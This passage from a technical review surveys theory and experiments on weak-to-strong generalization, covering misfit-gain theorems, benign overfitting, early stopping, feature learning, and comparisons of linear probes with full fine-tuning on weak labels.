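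They also trained heads to predict properties of molecules, using a large pretrained transformer as the student and much smaller ones as supervisors. For the best supervisor on a dataset about solubility in fat, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, and the student's actual error was 1.07. On a dataset about solubility in water, the figures were −0.89 and 1.39. A squared error cannot be negative, so the correction terms must have been large. Choosing the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit still picked the most accurate student on two of the three datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when another had 3.8. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer without correct labels would not know.

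Most weak-to-strong experiments train classifiers with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which obey a similar version of Pythagoras' theorem. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. For classification, averaged over inputs, their result is

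$$\text{CE}(f,s) \;\le\; \text{CE}(f,w) - \text{KL}(s\,\Vert\,w),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $f$, $w$ and $s$ are now probabilities.

An ordinary probe doesn't meet the conditions for this result. Standard training minimises $\text{KL}(w\Vert s)$, with the supervisor first, whereas the theorem requires the student first. The theorem also requires the set of possible students to be convex, and the set of ordinary probes is not. Each classification head turns its weighted sum into a probability through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves can have two steps, which no single head can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of $k$ heads, which adds an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. An ordinary two-class probe satisfies a similar identity, $\text{KL}(s\Vert f) = \text{KL}(w\Vert f) - \text{KL}(w\Vert s)$, if its features can express the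 truth and it has unlimited labels. But the errors in that identity have the truth second, while the usual test loss has it first.

With GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger GPT-2 models as students, mixtures of 100 heads always had a lower test loss than the supervisor on four language datasets, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to the features, because heads trained on correct labels also had a substantial test loss. When they scored against the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, instead of the labels themselves, misfit and gain were much closer. That supports the theorem, but this scoring leaves out the cost of freezing, because the new targets contain only what the frozen features can express. The students' accuracies were lower than those Burns and colleagues had reported for full fine-tuning.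 Mulgund and Pabbaraju give two reasons: they trained only the heads, and their unusual loss is harder to minimise.

### When supervisor and student use different features

A student can also gain by averaging out its supervisor's random errors. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a supervisor and a student that both have nearly adequate features. The supervisor learns from $n$ noisy labels, so its weights are slightly wrong in random directions. Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the numbers of feature directions that supervisor and student use, and let $d_o$ be their overlap, the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets. When the student learns from $N$ weak labels, the random part of its error, as a fraction of the supervisor's, is

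$$\frac{d_o + \dfrac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_o)}{d_w}.$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's random error in the directions they share, but extra weak labels average out the rest. In one simulation, the supervisor used 200 directions and the student used 100, with 10 shared. With 1,000 weak labels, the formula gives the student 14.5% of the supervisor's random error. With 90 shared directions, this rises to 50.5%.

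Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. A supervisor that relies on the car's shape will make mistakes that have little to do with the logo. For a student that relies on the logo, those mistakes resemble random noise and largely cancel out over many examples.

The formula covers only errors caused by noise in the supervisor's own training. If the supervisor is wrong because its features leave something out, more weak labels may not help, and in simulations with little noise the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. Dong and colleagues also trained probes to estimate people's ages from photographs, with the image model CLIP as the student and several ResNets as supervisors. PGR tended to be higher when the two models' features overlapped less. PGR also rose when they added random noise to the training labels, but the student didn't necessarily become more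 accurate, because noise makes the supervisor worse and so widens the gap to be closed.

Xue and colleagues study the errors that a supervisor makes because its features are inadequate. They compare the student with its own ceiling. Let $y$ list the correct answers on $n$ examples, and let $P_w$ and $P_s$ approximately project a list of answers onto what the supervisor's and the student's main features can express. Under their assumptions,

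$$\text{mean squared gap to the ceiling} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\rVert^2.$$

Here $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the correct answer that the supervisor cannot learn. Applying $P_s$ to it gives the portion that the student would have learned from correct labels. The weak labels don't contain this portion, so the student doesn't learn it from them.

Overlap with the supervisor's features hurts the student in the first result and helps it in the second because the two results describe different errors. The student copies the supervisor's random mistakes through the features they share, but a supervisor whose features cover more of the student's leaves out less of what the student could learn. Freezing the features can limit this copying by reducing the overlap, but it cannot restore information that is missing from the weak labels.

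### Fitting every label without repeating the errors

In the misfit theorem, a student gains by failing to fit the weak labels, but with finite data it can fit every training label and still correct the supervisor's errors on new inputs. Xue and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer $y$ is normally distributed with variance one. The supervisor's useful feature is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise. The best prediction from this feature is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, with mean squared error $0.4^2 + 0.24 = 0.40$.

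The student has $y$ itself as a feature, and a very large number of faint features that contain only noise. It learns $0.6y$ from the useful feature and uses the faint ones to memorise the rest of each training label. On a new input the faint features take unrelated values, so the memorised errors have almost no effect. The student therefore repeats the supervisor's underestimate of $y$ but drops the noise, which leaves an error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the task were only to predict the sign of $y$, the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time and the student almost always.

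The student's misfit is nearly zero on the training set but 0.24 on new inputs, which equals its gain. So a student can fit the weak labels perfectly in training without learning to imitate its supervisor.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct an extreme case of this idea. In their two-class task, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows, while a student trained on its labels approaches 100%. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor. It also fits every weak label exactly, using the smallest weights that do so.

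On a new input, the student's score has the form $\lambda x_\star + g$, where the sign of $x_\star$ gives the correct class and $g$ is independent noise with variance one. Its accuracy is then

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan\lambda,$$

or 75% for $\lambda = 1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$. Each weak label carries very little information about the correct class, but that information points in the same direction every time, so it accumulates over many labels. The supervisor's errors spread over a huge number of other directions, each of which has little influence on the student's predictions.

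This requires a student whose pretrained features give the correct direction far more weight than most others, and more weight than the supervisor's features do. If the two models had equally good features, the student could not perform well when its supervisor was close to guessing. There must also be enough weak labels, but not too many. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the features. A probe on 4,096 features reaches that point with tens of thousands of labels. After that, it can avoid only those supervisor errors that its features cannot express.

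### Limits on training and data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that the misfit theorem requires a student that cannot fit its supervisor's labels. Such a student may have different biases from its supervisor without being stronger. They instead study students that can fit the labels but stop training early.

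The supervisor and the student are both two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer is random and fixed, so each model is in effect a probe on random features. The supervisor has a limited number of features and the best possible weights for them, while the student has far more features. Gradient descent learns the stronger components of these features faster. After training time $t$, it has learned roughly a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a component with strength $\lambda$. At $t=5$, this is 99% for a component of strength 1 and 5% for one of strength 0.01. If the truth lies in the strong components and much of the supervisor's error lies in the weak ones, a student stopped at that time has learned most of the truth but little of that error.

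The effect can be large. In simulations with 16,384 student features and between 16 and 256 supervisor features, the student's lowest error was about $1.18\,L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. For a supervisor error of 0.2, this gives a student error of about 0.06. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, in this kind of model, if the supervisor makes the best use of its features, the student's error cannot shrink faster than the square of the supervisor's, so a very poor supervisor cannot produce an excellent student.

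When training continued to convergence, the student copied the supervisor and the gain disappeared, even though its features stayed frozen. When frozen features can express the supervisor's errors, something else must keep the student from fitting them. Early stopping can do this, but the simulations used the stopping time with the lowest true error, which a developer with only weak labels could not measure.

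Two papers from 2026 find related effects without relying on a chosen stopping time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the supervisor and student the same features and training method. Both train to convergence, yet the student can still outperform its supervisor if the number of weak labels is right. With $m$ labels, fewer than the number of features, the smallest weights that fit the labels lie in an $m$-dimensional part of the space, so the student can't completely reproduce its supervisor. There must be enough labels for the student to learn the true signal, but few enough that it doesn't also learn the supervisor's errors.

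How much this helps depends on which directions contain the true signal. If every direction had equal variance, the $m$ labels would confine the student to a random subspace, and it would lose the same proportion of the true signal as of the supervisor's error. It would then beat its supervisor only if the supervisor did worse than always predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi instead let the variance fall steadily from one direction to the next. The useful range of $m$ then depends on how fast the variance falls and how noisy the labels are, and it can split into two separate intervals.

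They then give the student more random features than the supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features. If labels are scarcer, adding too many of them brings the errors back. If features are scarcer, more labels only make the student's estimates more precise. A probe with many more labels than features is in this second case, so more weak labels should help it or at least do no harm. A fully fine-tuned model with billions of weights and thousands of labels looks more like the first case. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage, though those experiments did not test why.

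Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Because it sees random examples, the supervisor ends training with noise in its weights, and a student trained on its labels can remove some of that noise. For $N$ examples and an initial learning rate $\gamma$, training mainly learns directions with variance above about

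$$\frac{2\,\ln N\,\log_2 N}{\gamma N}$$

and leaves the weaker ones almost untouched. With a learning rate of 0.1, this threshold is 0.24 for 10,000 examples and 0.04 for 100,000. A longer run therefore learns finer details of the truth, but also more of the supervisor's noise. The student's learning rate and its number of examples set the filter, which doesn't depend on whether its features come from the last layer of a network or from somewhere else.

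### Treating full fine-tuning as linear regression

All of these theories describe students that are linear, or nearly linear, in fixed features. Several of the papers extend their results to full fine-tuning through the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats fine-tuning as linear regression on the network's gradients at its starting weights. Dong and colleagues use this approximation to extend their analysis of probes to fine-tuning in general. Wu and colleagues justify it for language models by citing *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi and colleagues, 2023).

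As Wu and Sahai note, the approximation holds only while the weights remain near their starting values. It can fail even for a tiny network, as in the two-dimensional example of feature distortion. The head started at zero there, and because the gradient with respect to the feature weights is multiplied by the head, that gradient also started at zero. The approximation therefore treats full fine-tuning as identical to linear probing and predicts 0.80 on the unseen input, whereas full fine-tuning actually gives 0.53. Starting the head from a language model's existing weights for the answer tokens avoids this failure, but a long training run can still move the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

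Where the approximation holds, the fine-tuned student builds no new features and differs from a probe only in which fixed features it uses. A theorem about frozen features then applies to both, so even if it correctly predicts weak-to-strong generalization, that isn't evidence for freezing the model over fine-tuning it.

Under this approximation, the fine-tuned student has all of the probe's features and many more, because the gradient with respect to the head consists of the probe's features. With unlimited weak labels and squared error, Li and Cai's equation applies to both students, so the fine-tuned student can lose no more of the truth than the probe and can filter out no more of the error. This is the trade-off in the three-dimensional example. With limited labels the comparison is less clear, because the fine-tuned student may fit its training labels in directions that hardly affect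 its predictions on new inputs, as in Xue and colleagues' example.

Xue and colleagues tested whether fixed features can predict the results of full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned every weight of Qwen-7B on labels from each of 28 smaller language models, using science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. For each supervisor, they calculated the size of $P_s(I-P_w)$ from the models' activations, without any correct labels. This size correlated strongly with Qwen-7B's final error. It still predicted the error well among the smaller supervisors, where model size was a poor predictor.

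The experiment shows that pretrained features help determine what a fully fine-tuned student learns. It compared supervisors without training a probe on Qwen-7B, so we can't tell from it whether freezing would have reduced the errors. Xue and colleagues used activations from throughout the network. Their predictions were worse when they used only the last layer, which they think is because layers interact during fine-tuning. A standard probe uses only the last layer, so analyzing its features may miss both errors and correct answers that full fine-tuning can learn.

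## What theory says when the student's features can change

Most proofs about weak-to-strong generalization, including the misfit theorem, assume that the student's features are frozen and only a head is trained. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani object that such proofs may miss part of what happens in practice, since Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they let the features change. A few papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse students whose features can change. They find that a student can learn features from weak labels that a probe would lack, but that long training on the same labels can destroy good features. None of these analyses includes a probe on the student's starting features, though it is often possible to work out from the set-up how one would perform.

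### Two gains that need no change in features

Moniri and Hassani describe three ways for a student to beat its supervisor, and two of them work with frozen features. In the simplest, both models are linear regressions with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and so pulls the weights towards zero. The supervisor learns from noisy but unbiased labels. If the true weights have length one, the best penalty for the supervisor is

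$$\lambda^\star = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $n$ the number of labels. A supervisor with a smaller penalty than this has fitted too much noise, and the student's own penalty can partly correct the mistake. If the supervisor's penalty is already at or above $\lambda^\star$, the student can never beat it.

For example, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, four labels per dimension and no penalty, the supervisor has a mean squared error of 0.33, excluding the noise in the test labels. A student with unlimited weak labels learns the supervisor's weights divided by $1 + \lambda_s$, where $\lambda_s$ is the student's penalty. With $\lambda_s = 1/3$, its error is 0.25, close to the 0.24 that the supervisor would have reached with the best penalty. A student with fewer weak labels than dimensions needs a penalty within a limited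 range to beat the supervisor, and sometimes no value works.

In the other frozen-feature mechanism, the student's penalty is lighter along a direction that pretraining has picked out. Moniri and Hassani show that this amounts to training a head on fixed pretrained features. If $\zeta$ is the correlation between that direction and the true weights, then

$$\text{student's error} - \text{supervisor's error} = \Delta - \zeta^2 \Delta_\Gamma,$$

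where $\Delta$ is the difference without the pretrained direction and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. With good enough features, the student can beat even a supervisor that has the best possible ridge penalty. Both of these students are probes, so neither mechanism gives a reason to fine-tune the features.

### Learning an easy feature while keeping a hard one

In the third mechanism, the features move. The correct answer is

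$$y = \sigma_e(x\cdot\beta_e) + \sigma_h(x\cdot\beta_h),$$

where $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are perpendicular directions. The function $\sigma_e$ has a linear trend, while $\sigma_h$ has none, as with $z^2 - 1$. A network with random features can detect the easy direction $\beta_e$ by averaging the inputs weighted by their labels, but that average contains nothing about the hard direction $\beta_h$. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, whereas logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

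Both models are two-layer networks whose heads stay fixed. The supervisor starts with random features, takes one gradient step on correct labels, and learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining. After one gradient step on the weak labels, its features provably respond to both directions. Moniri and Hassani warn that much longer training on the weak labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

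The theorem covers the student's features but not its accuracy. The student would need a suitable head to use both features well, and the weak labels are a poor guide to one because the supervisor's predictions hardly depend on the hard direction. A probe would have the same problem, since its frozen features would include the hard direction but fitting a head to the weak labels would do little to make the head use it. The probe might also approximate the linear part of the easy function with its random features. Moniri and Hassani don't compare the student with a probe, so it's unclear how much the gradient step adds.

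### Learning a feature that the supervisor cannot use

A student can also learn the hard feature from the weak labels, without any pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows this for small networks with image-like inputs. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the class and one with only noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one, because the tail is small or often out of view. In the paper's model, the hard signal for a class can appear with either sign.

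The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. If it responds positively to a hard signal, it responds negatively to that signal's opposite, so it is right only half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a ReLU network, which sets negative responses to zero before adding up the results, so it can use one filter for a hard signal and another for its opposite.

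The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy signal. In the simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% only hard signals and 30% both. About three quarters of the inputs with a hard signal therefore had the right label.

The student starts from small random weights and trains all its filters, while its head stays fixed. If weak labels are scarce, it can memorise each one, right or wrong, from the noise patch that came with it. As in Xue and colleagues' example, these memorised labels may do no harm. Oh and colleagues prove that the student fits every weak label and still makes almost no errors on new inputs if

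$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

is above a certain constant. Here $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of inputs with both types of signal, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the length of a hard signal, $\sigma_p$ the noise level and $d$ the dimension of a patch. This is benign overfitting. Below another constant the overfitting is harmful, and the student's error rate is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals.

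If weak labels are plentiful, the student learns the signals faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point the student predicts the true class of every training input, including those the supervisor mislabelled. Further training can undo this. The correctly labelled examples produce little gradient because the student already fits them, whereas the mislabelled ones still produce a lot. Their combined effect can push the student to unlearn the hard signals. This late stage appeared in simulations, and they explain it informally but don't prove it.

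The supervisor in these simulations was 85.1% accurate. The middle column is the ratio above, calculated from the simulation's settings.

| Weak labels | Ratio | Student's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect early on, then falls |

They found a similar but weaker pattern with handwritten digits, some of which they dimmed to make them hard to read. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of one to four points across five runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 points could be noise. Even a real drop would not show that changing features caused it, because Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that too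 many weak labels can also remove the gain when features are frozen. Burns and colleagues also saw students overfit to weak labels in some of their language-model experiments.

Oh and colleagues did not test a probe, and their student has no pretrained features to freeze. A probe on the student's random starting filters would probably do badly because, with the simulation's settings, the noise patch changes a random filter's response about 13 times as much as a hard signal does. A pretrained student might already have filters for the hard signals, which a probe would keep, but the analysis doesn't cover that case.

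### Searching within a pretrained subspace

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a setting where the true reward is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. The student's pretraining has narrowed each direction down to an $s$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, but hasn't found the direction itself. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task, and the neurons for the target task start at random within that task's subspace. The supervisor is a small network that has learned the target direction almost exactly but has learned nothing about the other tasks.

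Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input from the student's own pretrained distribution. Nearly all such inputs lie in the target subspace.
2. Get the supervisor's label, limit it to a narrow range, and replace the result $z$ with $z e^z$.
3. Take one gradient step on the directions of the student's neurons, leaving the head unchanged.

Let a neuron's alignment $a$ be the cosine of the angle between it and the target direction. A random neuron in the subspace starts with an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is larger than the $1/\sqrt{d}$ it would have in the whole space. The target reward has no linear or quadratic trend, so on untransformed labels alignment would grow at a rate proportional to $a^{p-1}$, where $p > 2$ is the degree of the lowest trend present. This rate is tiny when $a$ is small. If the reward function is symmetric around zero, the transformation in step 2 creates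 a quadratic trend, and alignment then grows at a rate proportional to $a$.

With $s = 128$ and $p = 4$, a typical neuron starts at an alignment of 0.09. If the constants were equal, it would take about 26 times as long to reach full alignment at a rate of $a^3$ as at a rate of $a$. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of inputs needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and hardly depends on $d$.

The other tasks' features survive mainly because the training inputs lie in the target subspace. A neuron that points mostly outside that subspace barely responds to these inputs, so it gets little gradient. The gradient on each neuron is also smaller for tasks that have many neurons or contribute little to the reward.

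Standard supervised fine-tuning can erase these features. In Awano and Suzuki's version, the student trains on the target task's true reward plus noise, with inputs from all directions and no transformation. Growth at a rate of $a^{p-1}$ strongly favours neurons that start out better aligned with the target direction. If another task resembles the target task, its neurons may already be better aligned with that direction than the target task's random neurons. The other task's neurons then turn towards the target direction first and lose the feature they had.

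A simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and two related tasks was consistent with this. After 10,000 steps on weak labels, the target neurons that had started favourably reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons kept their existing alignment. With supervised fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged even after 20 million steps, while neurons from the other task had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

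The two methods also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, so this comparison does not show that weak labels preserve features better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki defend it by arguing that standard fine-tuning uses a fixed labelled dataset, whereas their method can get the supervisor's label for any input. But a developer could also collect correct labels for inputs in the target subspace. Burns and colleagues trained the weakly supervised student and the ceiling model on the same kind of inputs. Awano and Suzuki also expect that explicit regularisation could prevent the forgetting.

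The theorem doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task either, because it guarantees the student's alignment only up to an error that includes the supervisor's misalignment. The student is stronger in the sense that it keeps features for other tasks, which the supervisor never had. The analysis leaves out the training of the head, so whether the student still predicts well on those tasks is an open question. Awano and Suzuki note that training the head on weak labels would drive its weights for the other tasks to zero, and they suggest penalising changes to those weights.

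They do not compare their student with a probe. A probe would keep every feature, but it would almost certainly fail on the target task. In the simulation, the correlation between a neuron's output and the target reward is roughly the fourth power of their alignment. That is about 0.00006 for a typical neuron at the start and 0.8 for one that has reached an alignment of 0.95. No head could predict the reward well from 64 typical starting neurons. The rival hypothesis is right in this case, because the frozen features capture almost none of the target reward.

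### How close the student must start

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how good the pretrained features must be. They reduce each model to a single unit vector. The truth is $f(v_\star\cdot x)$, the supervisor predicts $f(v_{\text{weak}}\cdot x)$ and the student predicts $f(w\cdot x)$, where $f$ is the same known function and again has no linear or quadratic trend. Pretraining gives the student the direction in which the inputs vary most, which helps only if that direction is close to $v_\star$.

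Without pretraining, $w$ starts almost perpendicular to the truth. If the number of labels is proportional to the number of dimensions, $w$ stays there even when every label is correct, so the ceiling model would be worse than the weak supervisor. This depends on the choice of $f$. Oh and colleagues' student also starts at random, but it can learn its task from there. Yao and colleagues also study pretraining checkpoints of real language models. They argue that pretraining is necessary for those models but accept that it isn't in every theoretical setting.

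A student that starts close enough to the truth can move closer. Let $D$ be the distance between $w$ and $v_\star$. Within a certain region around the truth, the gradient of the loss on weak labels satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\; w - v_\star\rangle \;\ge\; \mu D^2 - \phi D,$$

where $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss on correct labels, and $\phi$ is the most by which the supervisor's errors can change the average gradient. Gradient descent therefore pulls the student towards the truth as long as $D$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. For a student that starts inside the region, the expected squared distance after $T$ steps is at most

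$$r^T D_0^2 + (1-r^T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

plus a term that vanishes in high dimensions. Here $D_0$ is the distance from the truth to the edge of the region, $r$ is slightly less than one, $\delta$ sets the learning rate and $G$ bounds the noise in the gradients. As $T$ grows, the bound approaches the quantity in the large brackets. A smaller learning rate reduces the first term of this floor, but the second comes from the supervisor's systematic errors, and more training does not reduce it. For the three functions that Yao and colleagues worked out, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, though their simulations suggest that the real one can extend to about 50.

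The bound alone does not show that the student overtakes its supervisor. A student that copies the supervisor exactly has zero loss on the weak labels, and so zero gradient. If the supervisor lies inside the region, the inequality above then requires $\phi/\mu$ to be at least the supervisor's distance from the truth, which makes the floor at least twice that distance squared. If the supervisor lies outside the region, the student was already closer to the truth before training on any weak labels.

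The main simulation has a similar limitation. The supervisor's alignment with the truth was 0.5, and the students started at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. The students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were better than the supervisor from the beginning. They improved quickly and then levelled off, and with further training their error slowly rose towards the supervisor's. A separate simulation is more informative because one student started out worse than its supervisor and overtook it at moderate learning rates. At high learning rates, every student failed.

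The student can overtake the supervisor because the two can be wrong in different ways. Training turns $w$ towards $v_{\text{weak}}$, and the path between them may pass closer to the truth than either end does. The table below illustrates this for a supervisor with an alignment of 0.5, assuming that the two models' errors are perpendicular and that the student takes the shortest path. The table's numbers are not from the simulations.

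| Student's alignment at the start | Best alignment on the path | Alignment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Yao and colleagues' theory doesn't include a probe, but the probe's alignment would be the starting value in the first column of the table, because a head on a single frozen feature can only rescale it. Fine-tuning beats the probe from every starting alignment if training stops at the best point. If training runs to the end, fine-tuning beats the probe only when the student started out worse than the supervisor. The student that starts at 0.9 can gain only 0.01 in alignment by changing its feature, and it can lose 0.40 if it trains for too long.

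## Head-to-head results on the same weak labels

Theory does not settle which method is more accurate. In experiments with both methods on weak labels, fine-tuned students usually did better than probes, but there are few such experiments. The main one dates from 2023, and each of the later studies described below lacks some part of the comparison.

### OpenAI's probes in 2023

Burns and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on a subset of their language tasks, using base models from the GPT-4 family. With correct labels, full fine-tuning averaged 82% accuracy and linear probing 72%. They plotted the averages for weak labels without stating them, but they report that both methods did worse than with correct labels, so the probes averaged less than 72%. The fine-tuned students averaged noticeably less than 78%, the accuracy the researchers got by fine-tuning the model on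 weak labels and then training a linear probe on it with correct ones.

In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues used probes for both the supervisor and the student, freezing each model and training a new head on it. They trained each head for up to 200 passes over the data, in batches of 128, with no weight decay. They kept the version of the student that agreed best with the weak labels on held-out examples. Full fine-tuning used the same kind of stopping rule but only two passes, in batches of 32. They report that fine-tuning gave better results, but that the trends across model sizes were similar.

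This second comparison used different labels for the two kinds of student. The probes learned from the labels of a probe supervisor, and the fine-tuned students learned from those of a fine-tuned supervisor. If fine-tuning makes small models more accurate, as it did large ones, the fine-tuned students also had better labels, which may explain some of their advantage.

Because probes train quickly, the OpenAI team used them to try out ideas. One was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. Another was bootstrapping, in which each model in a series of increasing size learns from the previous model's labels. Both first worked well with probes and later helped fine-tuned students on some tasks. Two simpler penalties for unconfident predictions also helped probes in early tests, but with fine-tuning they generally did worse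 than the main confidence loss. Probe results are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what will work with full fine-tuning.

The frozen models may have had the knowledge needed to close the probes' ten-point deficit on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried prompting, which changes no weights. They put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt and had the model label a new one. Averaged over seven tasks, the largest students did about as well this way as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. The probes used only the final activations, and a prompt may lead the model to compute something that those activations would otherwise not contain in linear form. The comparison may overstate the benefit of prompting, because pretraining had probably included similar tasks.

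### LP-FT on weak labels

If a probe filters out errors but cannot learn the whole task, LP-FT might combine the strengths of both methods. Burns and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried restraining the student in other ways. They got no improvement from low-rank adaptation at any rank they tried, and no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They did not tune these methods fully and think some may still work with better settings.

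LP-FT may have helped little here for several reasons. It is meant to prevent feature distortion, which does little harm when the test examples resemble the training examples, as OpenAI's did. The ordinary fine-tuning runs also didn't start from a random head. Burns and colleagues add that their students were poor at imitating the weak labels. Restraining imitation can't help much when there is little of it, and they expect regularisation to matter more for students that can fit the weak labels well.

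### One ceiling or two

An image experiment in the same 2023 paper used only probes, so it doesn't compare them with fine-tuning, but it does show how much PGR depends on the choice of ceiling. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labelled ImageNet photographs. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Burns and colleagues froze both networks, trained linear heads on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and tested them on 10,000 other images.

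| Student | Accuracy on weak labels (%) | Accuracy on correct labels (%) | PGR, own ceiling | PGR, better ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both probes were more accurate than their supervisor, AlexNet, which scored 56.6%. The last column recalculates PGR for both students with a shared ceiling of 74.9%, the accuracy the vision transformer (ViT) reached with correct labels. This gives the ViT the higher PGR, whereas the ResNet's is higher when each student has its own ceiling. The ViT is also clearly the better classifier, since it was slightly more accurate with AlexNet's labels than the ResNet was with correct ones.

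A probe can likewise have a higher PGR but lower accuracy than a fine-tuned student, as in the earlier example.

Comparing each method with its own ceiling shows how much of its potential accuracy it keeps despite errors in the labels. In that example, weak labels lower the probe's accuracy by two points and the fine-tuned student's by eight, so the probe is less sensitive to them. Comparing both methods with a shared ceiling shows how much of the model's ability each one brings out. A developer choosing between the methods needs the second comparison, which requires only their accuracies.

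### Probes on Llama 3 8B

In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the OpenAI experiment with openly available models and included probes in several roles. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. On four, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left 21 that could show a difference. The researchers calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

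EleutherAI trained two kinds of probe on activations from layer 16 of the student's 32 layers. One was an ordinary linear probe, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts from the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and has no linear head. Both have a setting that ties predictions more closely to whatever stands out in the activations, and EleutherAI hoped the task would stand out more than the supervisor's mistakes.

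The probes played three parts:

- **Predicting.** The probe learned from the weak labels and then classified the test examples itself.
- **Filtering.** The researchers removed the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most strongly with the supervisor, and fine-tuned a student on the rest.
- **Relabelling.** The probe replaced the supervisor's labels on the training set with its own predictions, and a student learned from those.

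All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The probe experiments did badly on many datasets but beat the ordinary student on a few. Some PGRs were so low that the researchers left them off the graph. A very low PGR can mean that a probe was much worse than its supervisor. It can also result from a modest loss when the supervisor and ceiling are very close together, because PGR divides by the gap between them.

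Changing the settings did not fix the probes' poor results. Logistic regression worked best at about the penalty EleutherAI had chosen, "when it works at all". Using more than 50 neighbours helped on some datasets but made the results steadily worse on most. Middle layers seemed slightly better than early or late ones. OpenAI's probes used only the final activations, so probing an earlier layer might have narrowed their ten-point deficit, though the small differences between layers in Llama suggest that it would not have closed it.

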